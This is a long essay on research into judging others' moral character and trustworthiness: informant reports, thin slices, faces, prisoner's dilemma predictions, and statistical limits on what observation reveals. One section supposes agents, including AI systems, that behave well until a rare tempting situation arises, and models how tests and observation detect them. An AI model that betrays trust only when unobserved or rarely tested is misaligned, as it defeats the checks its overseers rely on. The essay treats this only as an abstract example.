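Agreement and disagreement between a person and the informants who know them may both be informative. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, divided moral impressions into three parts: shared moral character, which the person and the informants both see; moral identity, which only the person sees; and moral reputation, which only the informants see. They used two samples with 458 people in total and controlled for the tendencies to rate people favourably and to agree with any statement.

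The shared part accounted for less than a fifth of the overall impression in the first sample, which had 266 students, according to Kara-Yakoubian's (2024) report for the news site PsyPost, *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*. The students' private views of themselves accounted for about a quarter, and the informants' separate views for much less. Pringle and colleagues also found that positivity strongly influenced the ratings. Positivity can affect every rating without making informants agree, for example if one is generous and another is strict, so this finding need not contradict Helzer and colleagues, who found no halo effect on agreement.

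The part that people's self-ratings and their informants' ratings shared was small, but it was related to conduct. In the second sample, 192 people played a game in which each player decides how much money to put into a common fund. People who considered themselves moral, and whose informants agreed, tended to give more and were more respected by others. Someone deciding whom to trust should therefore give most weight to the points on which a person's own account and a friend's agree.

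### The Hadza rankings

The studies described so far come from the United States and Canada. In *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers Disagree on Perceptions of Moral Character*, Smith and Apicella (2020) looked for the same agreement among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, about 300 of whom still live by foraging. Hadza camps have about 30 members, who share food and depend on one another, so it should be easy for them to learn who is generous.

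*Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation* (Smith, 2019) reports rankings by 94 judges in 12 camps. An assistant showed each judge photographs of the adults in the camp and asked, "Who tells the fewest lies?" The judge chose a photograph, and the assistant took it away and repeated the question until everyone had a rank. The judges then did the same for who shared the most food, who worked hardest to get food and who had the best heart, the usual Hadza expression for a good person. They also ranked the men as hunters. Two judges refused to rank anyone on honesty, saying that everyone in their camp was a liar.

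Smith measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. In small groups W is above 0 even if the judges rank at random, so it helps to convert it. With m judges,

average correlation between two judges = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

The median W for honesty was .19, which with eight judges corresponds to a correlation of (8 × .19 − 1) / 7, or about .07. In Smith's statistical model, which combined the data from all the camps, the correlation for honesty in a camp of eight was lower, at .04. The model's correlations for the other traits were .03 for generosity, .04 for a good heart, .08 for hard work and .23 for hunting.

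The agreement on hunting suggests that the method worked. Hunting ability is hard to observe, because men mostly hunt alone and return with nothing on most days. Anthropologists need 200 to 600 days of records to estimate it reliably from what a man brings home. The judges also had similar ideas of what makes a good person, at least about hard work and generosity, but they disagreed about which campmates had these qualities.

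One explanation is that the Hadza do not differ from one another in stable ways. Smith supports this with a game that 383 Hadza played in one or more of four years between 2010 and 2016. Each player received four straws of honey and secretly decided how many to put in a box. The researchers added three straws for each straw contributed and divided the total equally among the players in the camp. People's contributions in an earlier year did not predict their later ones, but players contributed about half a straw more for every extra straw that their current campmates contributed on average.

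This is striking evidence that circumstances affect generosity, but it does not rule out a stable trait. Each player made only one decision a year, and single acts predict each other poorly even where traits exist. The estimate, based on 143 pairs of decisions, was also too imprecise to exclude a weak relation. Another possibility, which Smith raises, is that people treat different campmates differently. If a man always shares with one neighbour and never with another, the two will disagree about his generosity even though each is right about how he treats them. Judges may also have had little time to observe one another, because only about a fifth of a person's campmates stay the same from one year to the next.

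The contrast with Americans is also small, except in one group. Two American informants agreed on honesty at .09, compared with .04 for two Hadza judges. Informants for the students in Helzer and colleagues' study agreed on overall character at .08. Only the informants for the older, settled residents agreed much more than the Hadza did, at .36.

### Is duty easier to see?

Hard work is the closest to duty of the traits the Hadza ranked. Agreement on it was low, but in Smith's model there was a 92% probability that it was higher than agreement on honesty. Someone who works hard to find food brings some back, at least on good days, and everyone in the camp can see it. Temperance, the trait Americans agreed on most, is also visible in what people do.

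Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, had 79 students wear a small audio recorder for four days. They compared the recordings with ratings, by the students and by informants who knew them, of how often the students did 20 everyday things. For two ordinary obligations, the informants' ratings correlated more strongly with the recordings than the students' own ratings did (.33 against .07 for attending class, and .35 against .25 for time spent at work). For arguing, the students' own ratings correlated .28, and the informants' ratings did not predict the recordings at all. Many of the informants lived elsewhere, so they may have inferred class attendance from what they knew of the student in general.

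But going to class and to work is only the visible part of duty, and acquaintances have little evidence about the part nobody watches. A nurse's colleagues know whether she arrives on time for every shift, but they may not know whether she checks on a sleeping patient when she is alone on the ward at night.

### Checking informants against conduct

Informants can agree with the target and still be wrong, as Bollich found by comparing both sets of reports with audio recordings.

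McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, obtained a better result by testing behaviour under real temptation. Their 276 participants played a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenters triple it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Because the players were anonymous and the sender had no recourse if the recipient kept everything, returning money directly tested trustworthiness. Afterwards, 587 friends, relatives, partners and other acquaintances rated the players' character.

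Informants' ratings of players' trustworthiness correlated .21 with the share of money the players returned, compared with .02 for the players' ratings of themselves. Choosing the more trustworthy of two players by informants' ratings would be right about 57% of the time, while choosing by the players' own ratings would be hardly better than chance. The informants had not seen the game and knew the players from different situations, so even a correlation of .21 suggests that they had learned something general about the players.

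Two hundred players returned for a second session at least a week later. McAuliffe and colleagues compared the informants' ratings with a general measure of cooperation, based on what returning money had in common with two other decisions in the games. This measure correlated with rated trustworthiness at .33 in the first session and .24 in the second. It correlated more weakly with the informants' ratings of altruism and of trust in others, and those correlations were no longer significant in the second session.

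*Seeing is Knowing* (Thielmann, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017), which McAuliffe and colleagues also cite, used the dictator game. One player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger who has no say. Adding other people's reports of a player's fairness to the player's self-report improved predictions of how much the player gave. But in McAuliffe and colleagues' own study, informants' ratings of altruism correlated only .03 with giving in the game. Their questionnaire asked how often the person had done things like volunteer for a charity or help someone move house, which may depend as much on opportunity as on generosity.

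Informants therefore know something about character, but how accurate they appear depends on which behaviour researchers compare their judgments with. Some of the students Bollich recorded may have had few chances to express sympathy, whereas the trust game players who received money all faced the same decision and had a reason to behave badly.

### Knowing someone and liking them

The people who know a target best usually like them. Almost all of McAuliffe and colleagues' informants were relatives, friends or romantic partners, and the targets had chosen them. In Helzer and colleagues' study, informants rated targets higher than the targets rated themselves on every trait except compassion.

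Affection may be one reason the students' informants agreed so little. Many of them were parents, and their ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, as if they had trouble identifying the less moral students. Helzer and colleagues suggest they may have blamed a callous act on immaturity or peer pressure without changing their opinion of the student's compassion. The informants may also have disagreed because they had known the students at different ages. A parent was summarising a whole childhood, while a friend from university had seen only the last year or two.

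Statistical corrections for liking can't fix the bias that arises when people choose their own informants. Someone who has cheated a former flatmate is unlikely to name that flatmate, so the person with the most damaging evidence is usually left out. Employers who ask applicants for references have the same problem. They could look for people with less reason to be loyal, but those people have usually seen less of the applicant.

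### Asking several people

The Spearman-Brown formula, which applies to informants as well as tests, shows how much reliability improves when several informants' ratings are averaged. If any two informants' ratings of overall character correlate at .24, the average of five has a reliability of (5 × .24) / (1 + 4 × .24), or .61. For honesty, where the correlation is only .09, the average of five has a reliability of .33. Reaching .61 would take sixteen informants, and few people have that many acquaintances who know them well enough to judge.

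Reliability is still not accuracy, because errors that informants share do not cancel out. If one informant's rating correlates with conduct at v, and any two informants agree at r, then for k informants

correlation of the average with conduct = v × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

In Vazire and Mehl's study, a single friend's ratings correlated .23 with the recorded behaviour. If informants agreed with one another at .24, averaging the ratings of three should have raised this to about .33, but it rose only to .26. This may be partly because the single friend was the one who had known the student longest, and so was already a better judge than a typical informant. Three people from the same circle may also have heard the same stories and have the same gaps in their knowledge. A landlord, a former colleague and a sibling are likely to tell an observer more than three close friends would.

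## How much can a stranger learn in a few minutes?

A landlord choosing between applicants for a flat may have only a short conversation to go on. Psychologists have studied such judgements by showing observers thin slices, which are recorded samples of a stranger's behaviour shorter than about five minutes, and comparing the observers' judgements with independent information about that person.

### Accuracy from clips of under five minutes

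*Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) pooled 44 studies of judgments based on brief observation, which gave 38 independent results. In a typical study, observers heard short recordings of therapists talking to patients and rated how warm, anxious or competent the therapist sounded. The researchers averaged the ratings and correlated them with an outcome, such as a supervisor's opinion of the therapist. Ambady and Rosenthal left out studies that used self-reports as the outcome, because self-reports depend partly on how well people know themselves.

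The average correlation was .39, and individual results ranged from .10 to .87. Rosenthal or his former students had worked on 21 of the 38, but the 17 from other laboratories also averaged .39.

Longer clips did not clearly make judgements more accurate. The average correlation was .33 for clips of under 30 seconds and .45 for clips of four to five minutes, but the trend across all lengths was not statistically significant. Ambady and Rosenthal concluded that people may judge as accurately from half a minute as from five. But the analysis had only seven results for the shortest clips and four for the longest, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for longer viewing. Observers also predicted different things in the long-clip studies than in the short-clip ones.

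In a later online experiment, 431 people watched recordings of strangers that lasted 30 seconds, one minute, three minutes or five minutes, and rated the strangers on the "Big Five", the broad traits that most personality questionnaires cover. Observers could tell the strangers apart to some extent at every length. Over all five traits together, they were no more accurate after five minutes than after 30 seconds, although the experimenters had expected accuracy to rise with length. Judgements of extraversion became steadily more accurate with longer recordings, while judgements of openness to new ideas and experiences became less accurate. For conscientiousness, the trait closest to duty, accuracy neither rose nor fell steadily.

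This pattern makes sense if extra minutes help only to the extent that they contain relevant behaviour. A sociable person has more chances to be sociable in five minutes than in one. But someone chatting to a camera or a new acquaintance rarely has an obligation to fulfil or neglect, however long the recording lasts.

### What the observers were predicting

Few of the 38 results concerned moral character. Ambady and Rosenthal sorted them into three groups.

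| Kind of outcome | Results | Average correlation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 11 | .41 | Depression in patients, supervisors' ratings of therapists |
| Social | 11 | .47 | Effectiveness of teachers, teachers' bias towards pupils |
| Deception | 16 | .31 | Whether someone in a recording was lying |

The highest correlation, .87, came from a study in which observers identified depressed patients from two minutes of behaviour. Depression can affect a person's expression and movements continuously, so almost any two minutes will show some of it. Only one of the 38 results was about trustworthiness, and the people being judged were interviewers. The deception results come closest to measuring honesty, but spotting one lie told at an experimenter's request does not show whether the speaker usually lies.

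Ambady and Rosenthal expected some traits to be harder to see than others. They suggested that people recognise anger, fear and dominance quickly because survival may depend on it, whereas judging someone's reliability takes more inference. They also suggested that honesty may be easier to detect in a salesman than in a teacher. Neither idea was a finding of the meta-analysis, but the second is plausible, because a salesman often has something to gain by misleading a customer, so his behaviour in the shop reveals more about his honesty.

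### One observer is less accurate than forty

The figure of .39 also overstates how accurately one person can judge. Ambady and Rosenthal defined accuracy as the match between the outcome and the combined judgement of a group of observers, with a median of 37 observers per study.

The formula for averaging informants' ratings gives a rough idea of how much a group gains over one observer. Suppose that any two observers' ratings correlate at .20. Averaging 37 observers then multiplies the accuracy of one by

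√(37 / (1 + 36 × .20)) = √4.51, or about 2.1

If observers' averaged ratings correlate .39 with the outcome, one observer's ratings would therefore correlate about .18 with it. With two equal groups, the averaged ratings would be right about 70 times in 100, and one observer's about 59. Someone guessing without a clip would be right 50% of the time, not "about 30%", the figure Ambady and Rosenthal contrast with 70%. A landlord judging applicants alone would make perhaps 9 more correct decisions in 100 than by tossing a coin, if applicants' character is as visible as the outcomes in these studies.

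### Trustworthiness from a face

People also judge strangers from much less than a conversation, such as the photo in an online profile. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) reports two meta-analyses of such judgements. The first tested whether people whose faces are rated as more trustworthy really are more trustworthy, and found a correlation of .14. The second tested whether raters beat chance, and found an effect of .27. The second figure is larger, but that doesn't necessarily mean faces hold more information than the first suggests, because raters can beat chance quite consistently even if each is right only slightly more than half the time.

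The observers also judged aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness more accurately than honesty, criminality or whether someone would repay money entrusted to them. So faces seem least informative about the kinds of trustworthiness that matter most to a landlord or an employer. Foo and colleagues conclude that accuracy this modest is "unlikely to be of practical utility". They add that most of the studies came from Western countries and many reported their methods unclearly.

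The choice of photographs can also make observers look more accurate than they are. An earlier team had found that people rated winners of the Nobel Peace Prize and similar honours as more trustworthy than criminals on America's Most Wanted list. Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, suspected that the observers were reacting to the police photographs. They had students rate 38 Peace Prize winners and 38 little-known celebrities who had been arrested. When the celebrities appeared in their mug shots, they scored 3.13 out of 7 and the prize winners 4.23. When other students saw press photographs of the same celebrities, the celebrities scored 4.02 and the prize winners 3.96.

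Rule and colleagues then compared faces in more similar photographs. Observers could not tell executives who had committed corporate crimes from those who had not, or war criminals from military heroes. In another experiment, the researchers photographed 46 students and gave them a test with a cash prize, on which they could cheat by working past the time limit. Observers agreed with one another about which students looked trustworthy, but their ratings did not predict who had cheated. They could judge from the same faces, to some extent, how extraverted the students were and how well they did on the test, so carelessness alone does not explain why they failed to identify the cheaters.

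The researchers also scanned the brains of 14 women as they looked at the faces, in case observers had noticed something they could not put into words. The amygdala, a region involved in evaluating faces, responded to how trustworthy a student looked but not to whether the student had cheated. Across the three studies of criminals and cheats, the average effect was .03, not distinguishable from zero.

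Financial incentives do not seem to make these judgements more accurate. In Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, 131 students decided whether to trust people shown in photographs, and another 266 predicted how trustworthy such people would be. Both groups had a financial reason to judge correctly, but neither their decisions nor their predictions were related to how the people in the photographs had behaved.

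If faces do carry a little information about trustworthiness, this may be because of how other people react to them. Slepian and Ames (2016) propose that people come to accept the expectations that their appearance creates, and then act on them. For example, someone whom strangers have always trusted with their keys may start to see himself as trustworthy. If this is right, the face predicts conduct because it helped shape that conduct, not because it reveals a trait that was already there. The prediction could then fail for a person who grew up among people with different ideas of what a trustworthy face looks like.

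### What happens when most people are trustworthy

An example makes Foo and colleagues' doubts about practical use clearer. Their correlation of .14 means about 57 correct judgements in 100 when trustworthy and untrustworthy people are equally common, but most landlords face a different mix. Suppose 10 in 100 applicants are untrustworthy, and a landlord judges each group correctly 57% of the time.

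| | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord flags as untrustworthy | 5.7 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Landlord does not flag | 4.3 | 51.3 | 55.6 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The landlord flags about 44 applicants, and fewer than six of them are untrustworthy. A flagged applicant therefore has about a 13% chance (5.7 / 44.4) of being untrustworthy, compared with 10% before the landlord looked.

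A landlord who turns away everyone who looks untrustworthy avoids about six bad tenants but rejects about 39 good ones. One who ignores faces and assumes that every applicant is trustworthy is right 90% of the time.

Even at 70% accuracy, the hit rate that corresponds to Ambady and Rosenthal's correlation of .39, most of the applicants the landlord flagged would be trustworthy. The landlord would flag 7 untrustworthy applicants and 27 trustworthy ones, so a flagged applicant would have only a 21% chance of being untrustworthy.

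### The prisoner's dilemma

The observers in these studies could not question the people they were judging, and many of those people had no particular reason to hide what the observers wanted to know. Economists and psychologists have therefore also had strangers talk face to face and then predict how the other person will treat them when money is at stake. They usually use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect.

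Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan used these payoffs in a 1993 experiment:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $2 each | $0 for you, $3 for the other |
| You defect | $3 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a dollar more. But if both players defect, each gets $1 instead of the $2 they would have got by cooperating. The game has the same structure with other sums as long as the payoffs keep this order and mutual cooperation pays the pair more in total than one player exploiting the other. A player who promises to cooperate and does so, when nobody can enforce the promise, has given up money to honour the other player's trust, which is close to the definition of trustworthiness.

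Frank and his colleagues put 99 strangers into groups of three. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a game, and could make promises about it. In the game, each player chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted whether they would cooperate. The predictions were more accurate than chance.

When most players cooperate, an observer who always predicts cooperation will be right most of the time without having learned anything about them, so chance accuracy here is above 50%. In one later study, players who already knew each other predicted correctly in 70% of cases, but chance alone would have produced 74.5% because cooperation was so common. Researchers therefore often report an odds ratio, which is the odds that an observer predicts cooperation for a player who cooperates, divided by the same odds for a player who defects. A ratio of 1 means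 that the predictions contain no information, and a ratio of 2 means that the odds are twice as high for a cooperator.

### Six studies, one of them a failure

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016, *We can see inside*) collected every study they could find in which players talked, knew that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, and predicted each other's decisions. Besides the 1993 experiment, they found two successful replications, by Jeannette Brosig in 2002 and by Lawrence Reed and colleagues in 2012. They reanalysed Brosig's data with a method that accounts for the same person making several predictions, and obtained an odds ratio of 2.58.

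They also ran three studies of their own. The first, with 60 students, was a pilot for a different experiment. They expected it to reproduce the original result, but it did not, giving an odds ratio of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.73). They wondered whether small changes to the method were the reason, so they followed the 1993 procedure more closely with 84 students. This time the ratio was 2.19, though the interval began at 1.03, barely above the 1 expected by chance. In the third study, 158 students knew that their partners would learn what they had decided, and the ratio was 4.00.

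Across all six studies the pooled odds ratio was 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. If an observer is equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, and p is the share of each group that the observer gets right, then

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 2.19 makes p about 60%, with an interval from about 54% to 65%. This is clearly better than chance, and it is more believable because Sparks and colleagues included their own failed study. But the studies' results varied much more than sampling error would explain, so 60% is an average over conditions that probably differ in difficulty. The failed study had the largest groups, with up to four people sharing 25 minutes, and Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that each player may have learned too little about the others.

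The second and third studies had no screening for acquaintance, so some of their students may also have known each other. That probably matters little. In Brosig's study, the few players who knew each other predicted each other perfectly, but removing them lowered the odds ratio only to 2.34.

Observers predicted cooperation too often. If they predicted it for 80 in 100 cooperators, an odds ratio of 2.19 would mean that they also predicted it for about 65 in 100 defectors. Sparks and colleagues think this bias may be sensible if losing one game does less harm than missing a good partner, but it would be unwise for someone handing over their savings.

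### Why an incentive to deceive matters

A player who plans to defect earns $3 if the other player cooperates and only $1 otherwise, so before the game they have good reason to seem friendly and promise to cooperate. The depressed patients and the teachers in the thin-slice studies had much less to gain by hiding what observers were trying to see. Judging people accurately is therefore harder when players know about the prisoner's dilemma beforehand. It is also more relevant to daily life, where people who mean to cheat generally try to look honest.

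Sparks and colleagues made the test even stricter by excluding players who openly said they would defect. These players' partners always believed them, so counting those predictions would have raised the accuracy without showing any skill at detecting hidden intentions.

But announcing the game also helps the observer, because the players can discuss the decision that the observer has to predict. One player can ask another for a promise and listen to how they give it. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, removed both this opportunity and the incentive to deceive by telling 105 students about the game only after they had talked in groups of three for ten minutes. Each player had $3 to keep or to transfer to another player, who would receive double the amount.

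The players cooperated in 66% of their decisions. They correctly predicted how the others would treat them 109 times out of 206, and chance would have produced 108 correct predictions. They did no better at predicting how the other two would treat each other, although they earned a dollar for every correct guess.

More than nine in ten players made the same decision towards both partners, so there was something to predict. But in 87% of cases, players expected a partner to treat them as they had just treated that partner. They had made their own decisions before being asked for predictions, so they may have been justifying a choice or assuming that others were like them. Outsiders who watched a video of the conversation had no decision to justify, but those who knew about the game beforehand also guessed at chance level. Those who learned about it only afterwards did slightly better, with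 228 correct guesses when 210 were expected by chance. The difference fell just short of statistical significance and came entirely from outsiders who watched people of the opposite sex, which nobody had predicted.

Ten minutes of small talk seems to fail at the first step of Funder's model, because two students comparing their courses do little that bears on whether they would keep $3 at the other's expense. However, Manson and colleagues describe an experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues in which strangers who had talked face to face before an unannounced game predicted each other's choices better than strangers who had chatted online. DeSteno's team also found that people who often crossed their arms, leaned back or touched their hands and face gave less, but Manson and colleagues coded the same gestures and found no connection with defection.

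Besides being announced, some of the games allowed three times as much conversation as Manson and colleagues' study. Even so, an observer probably learns more by raising the matter that requires trust than by making small talk. A landlord who asks how an applicant handled a dispute over a deposit gives the applicant a reason to lie, but the answer may still be relevant to the tenancy.

After half an hour of such talk, a stranger may know roughly as much as some friends do. In McAuliffe and colleagues' study, friends' and relatives' ratings of trust game players correlated at .21 with the players' conduct, which also corresponds to about 60 correct judgements in 100 for two equal groups. But the strangers had an advantage over the friends, because they had just discussed the decision with the person who was about to make it.

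### Do observers know when they are right?

An observer who is right 60% of the time could still do well by acting only on the judgements most likely to be correct. A landlord, for example, might reject an applicant only when certain, and otherwise ask for references. This works if more confident judgements are also more accurate.

People's confidence in their impressions from faces does not show how accurate those impressions are. In *The Accuracy and Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions from Faces*, Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2020) asked 223 Dutch students to rate photographs of German women on the Big Five and to say how confident they were in each rating. They offered one €50 voucher for the most accurate ratings and another to the student whose confidence best matched their accuracy. The ratings were unrelated to the women's self-descriptions, whether the students felt confident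 or not. Students were more confident when their ratings were further from those self-descriptions, possibly because people who feel sure choose extreme ratings, which miss by more when they are wrong.

In a second study, 423 Americans looked at 90 pairs of faces and chose the more extraverted person in each. After each choice, they could keep ten coins or bet them on being right. They chose correctly 51.1% of the time and were no more accurate when they bet. Afterwards they estimated that they had got 63% right, and 84% overestimated their score. Participants who gave the highest estimates had been no more accurate than the others.

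If observers are right only by luck, their confidence cannot predict their accuracy, so these studies cannot show whether people know when they have judged someone correctly with more information. The studies also concerned general personality, and Jaeger and colleagues knew of no evidence on confidence in judgements of trustworthiness from faces. However, they report that earlier studies using videos or short meetings found that people had limited insight into their own accuracy. In another experiment they cite, observers were most confident about extraversion, which was also the only trait they judged accurately. People may therefore have some idea of which traits they can judge, even if they cannot tell which of their impressions are accurate.

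The prisoner's dilemma studies give slightly more reason to trust a feeling of certainty. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that players were more confident in predictions that turned out to be correct. Those players had talked to the other person for at least ten minutes about a decision both were about to make, so they had heard something that could justify their confidence.

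## Would watching for longer settle the matter?

If a stranger can learn roughly as much from half an hour of talk as some friends know, long acquaintance must provide less evidence of trustworthiness than the number of hours suggests. This is partly because good behaviour on many ordinary occasions reveals little about what someone would do on a rare one. Even a complete record of what someone does can also leave open why they do it.

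### What 300 clean observations show

Suppose the treasurer of a sports club has handled the takings honestly 300 times, and a second person checked the money every time. By the usual statistical convention, this record only just rules out a 1% rate of theft, although most members would put the rate at zero. A treasurer who stole at random on 1% of occasions would still have a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of being honest 300 times in a row.

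Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three. After n observations without a failure, at 95% confidence,

highest failure rate compatible with the record ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of .05, which is about −3. The approximation is good once n is above 30. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean occasions, or nearly 58 years of weekly takings.

The limit is the highest plausible rate of theft, not an estimate of the actual rate. Most treasurers with such a record probably never steal, and an observer who knows this can be more confident than the rule alone would justify. But even a 1% rate would give a 63% chance of at least one theft over the next 100 occasions.

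The rule also assumes that all the occasions are alike. If the treasurer handled about £200 each time, the record puts no limit on what would happen with £20,000, because nobody has seen the treasurer handle that much.

### A betrayal that is possible once in 500 occasions

Suppose that 5% of agents, whether people or AI systems, would betray trust, but only in a situation that arises by chance once in 500 occasions. For a treasurer, that might be receiving a large cash donation that nobody else knows about. The other 95% never would. An observer watches one agent on 100 occasions and sees nothing wrong.

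A trustworthy agent always produces a clean record, while an untrustworthy one produces it whenever the tempting situation doesn't arise, which has a probability of (499/500)¹⁰⁰, or about .82. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent is untrustworthy fall from 5/95 to (5/95) × .82, or .043, so the probability falls from 5% to about 4.1%.

Now suppose the observer uses a test that catches 80% of untrustworthy agents and never flags a trustworthy one. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, so a single pass lowers the suspicion to about 1%.

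| What the observer has seen | Chance that the agent is untrustworthy |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| 100 clean occasions | 4.1% |
| 500 clean occasions | 1.9% |
| 1,000 clean occasions | 0.7% |
| One passed test, no other observations | 1.0% |

The test is about as informative as 800 ordinary occasions, because it puts the agent in a diagnostic situation, while an observer who only watches has to wait for one. These figures overstate how informative watching is, since they assume that the observer would notice any betrayal. If half of all betrayals went unnoticed, 100 occasions with no observed betrayal would lower the suspicion only to 4.5%.

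If a second test catches 80% of the untrustworthy agents who passed the first, an agent who passes both has about a 0.2% chance of being untrustworthy. But if those untrustworthy agents passed because the sum of money was too small to tempt them, we would learn nothing by repeating the test with the same sum. And if 5% of trustworthy agents also failed the first test, perhaps through carelessness, an agent who failed it would have only a 46% chance of being untrustworthy.

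### Why averaging ordinary acts does not help

Averaging many acts makes a measure of someone's usual conduct more reliable, as the Spearman-Brown formula shows, but the agents in this example differ only in a rare situation. The trustworthy ones behave well on 100% of occasions and the others on 99.8%. An observer could measure both averages very precisely and still be unable to tell which kind of agent they were watching until they had seen that agent in the rare situation.

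Ordinary acts would be much more useful as evidence if people who commit large betrayals also commit more small ones. Suppose trustworthy agents commit some minor lapse, such as rounding up an expense claim, on 1% of occasions and untrustworthy agents on 3%. The chance of 100 occasions without a lapse is then about 37% for trustworthy agents and 5% for untrustworthy ones. A record that clean would bring the probability that an agent is untrustworthy below 1%, which is a better result than the test gives.

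So the value of watching depends on whether people who are dishonest in small matters are also dishonest in large ones. The research on cheating suggests that this is mainly true when the temptations are similar, so a club worried about its treasurer would learn more from the treasurer's expense claims than from punctuality or manners. Even expense claims may be a poor guide if the treasurer would never bother to steal £10 but might steal £20,000.

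### What people say they would do in danger

Situations that show whether someone is courageous are especially hard to find. In the diary study reported in *Personality processes of everyday moral courage*, 430 of the 1,108 participants reported encountering no norm violations in a week. Someone who had followed those 430 people everywhere that week would probably have learned nothing about whether they step in. Participants reported an average of 1.77 violations each, so an observer would have to stay with a typical participant constantly for nearly six weeks to see them face ten.

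When participants saw a violation, differences between people accounted for 29.5% of the variation in whether they reported stepping in, so people seem to differ in moral courage. Participants also stepped in more often when there was a victim and when they knew somebody involved. Those who described themselves as alert to moral questions reported more violations but were not significantly more likely to act. Willingness to take risks did not predict action either.

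An observer who lacks better evidence may ask people what they would do. Researchers at the VU University in Amsterdam compared such predictions with what people did. An experimenter told 149 students, one at a time, that participants in an earlier study of sensory deprivation had panicked, and that he had refused to stop when two of them asked. He said he wanted to repeat the study with students, and asked each student to write an enthusiastic statement recommending it to people they knew, without mentioning the risks. The next room contained forms for reporting him anonymously to a university committee. The story was invented, but the students believed it.

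The researchers gave a description of the situation to another 138 students and asked them how they would react.

| Response | Predicted by students who read about it | Observed in students who faced it |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and report nobody | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 9.4% |

If the two groups were alike, at least 73 in 100 students would have predicted that they would resist and then complied. Saying they would resist is therefore almost no evidence that they will. Even if everyone who resisted had predicted resisting, at least 95% of those who complied would have predicted it too, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.05. Hearing a student say they would resist would raise the probability that they do from 23.5% to no more than 24.4%.

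The students also filled in personality questionnaires after the experiment. Those who complied, those who refused and those who reported did not differ significantly on any of the six traits measured, including honesty-humility. Since only 35 students did anything other than comply, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

One proposed explanation for such mistaken predictions is that people who are calm underestimate how strongly fear or embarrassment will affect them. If so, most of them mean it when they say they would be brave. An observer who has only ever seen them calm has the same difficulty predicting how they would act when afraid or embarrassed.

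The gap also appears outside studies of obedience. Labhardt, McKillop and colleagues (2025) note in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* that research on bystanders to sexual assault typically relies on what people say they intend to do, which can differ considerably from what they do. Baumert (2020) reports in *Intervention against others' norm violations under ambiguity* that estimates of how often people intervene courageously vary strikingly with the method used.

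Stated and actual courage may even depend on different traits. In one pair of studies, psychologists first described a theft to participants and asked whether they would intervene. The answers were related to participants' confidence in their own abilities, social anxiety and tendency to excuse wrongdoing. When the psychologists then staged the theft in front of participants, none of these traits predicted who intervened. The only trait that did was beneficiary sensitivity, which is how readily someone notices and minds an injustice that benefits them.

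The diary study does not fit this pattern well, because confidence and a reluctance to excuse wrongdoing both predicted intervention. Participants reported their own behaviour, so confident people may have remembered themselves as braver than they were. But the diaries also covered many occasions, while a staged theft records only one act, and any trait will predict a single act poorly.

Failing to act is not clear evidence of cowardice either. In two other experiments, with 248 and 131 participants, researchers staged a theft and interviewed the people in the room immediately afterwards. Most had neither tried to stop the thief nor told the experimenter, and many said they had been confused or had not been paying attention. Baumert also found that people can be strongly discouraged from stepping in when they are unsure whether anyone is doing wrong, though some will accept a cost to find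 out. An observer therefore needs to know whether a bystander understood what was happening before drawing conclusions from their inaction.

### Arranging a diagnostic situation

Researchers can create a mild version of danger by having people risk money to object, rather than asking how brave they would be. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* describes a game, used in six studies, in which one player, chosen by chance, controls everybody's payout. That player keeps $9.40 that could have been shared, takes $11.50 from others and excludes some of them from payment. Participants can send the player a protest message, but they risk being excluded too, and they see that three other people have stayed silent.

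Losing a few dollars is still very different from risking injury. *Standing-up against moral violations* recounts how people protesting against a Ku Klux Klan rally in 1996 knocked down and beat a passer-by wearing a Confederate flag. Keshia Thomas, an 18-year-old Black woman protesting with them, shielded him with her body until the police arrived. Seeing her object to unfairness in a laboratory game might have given an observer some reason to expect this, but nobody knows how strong a reason.

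Duty is easier to test, because the situation that reveals it is a lack of supervision, which involves no danger. The German church tax let researchers study such a situation on a large scale. An employer can do something similar by checking work that staff did not expect anyone to check, such as the last pages of a long inventory. A hundred hours of watching the same staff would mostly show how they work when a manager is present. But staff who discover that their manager has set traps for them may stop feeling any obligation to the firm.

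### One act, several motives

Even an observer who saw everything a person did, including in rare situations, might still be unsure of their motives. Kant's shopkeeper could charge fair prices out of honesty, prudence or fear of the magistrate, and no number of ordinary sales will show which.

Watching the shopkeeper serve an unusual customer might settle the matter. If a traveller will never return, the shopkeeper has no prudent reason to charge him fairly, but he still has reason to fear a magistrate standing nearby. If he overcharges the traveller only when the magistrate is away, he was probably not acting from honesty when he charged fairly.

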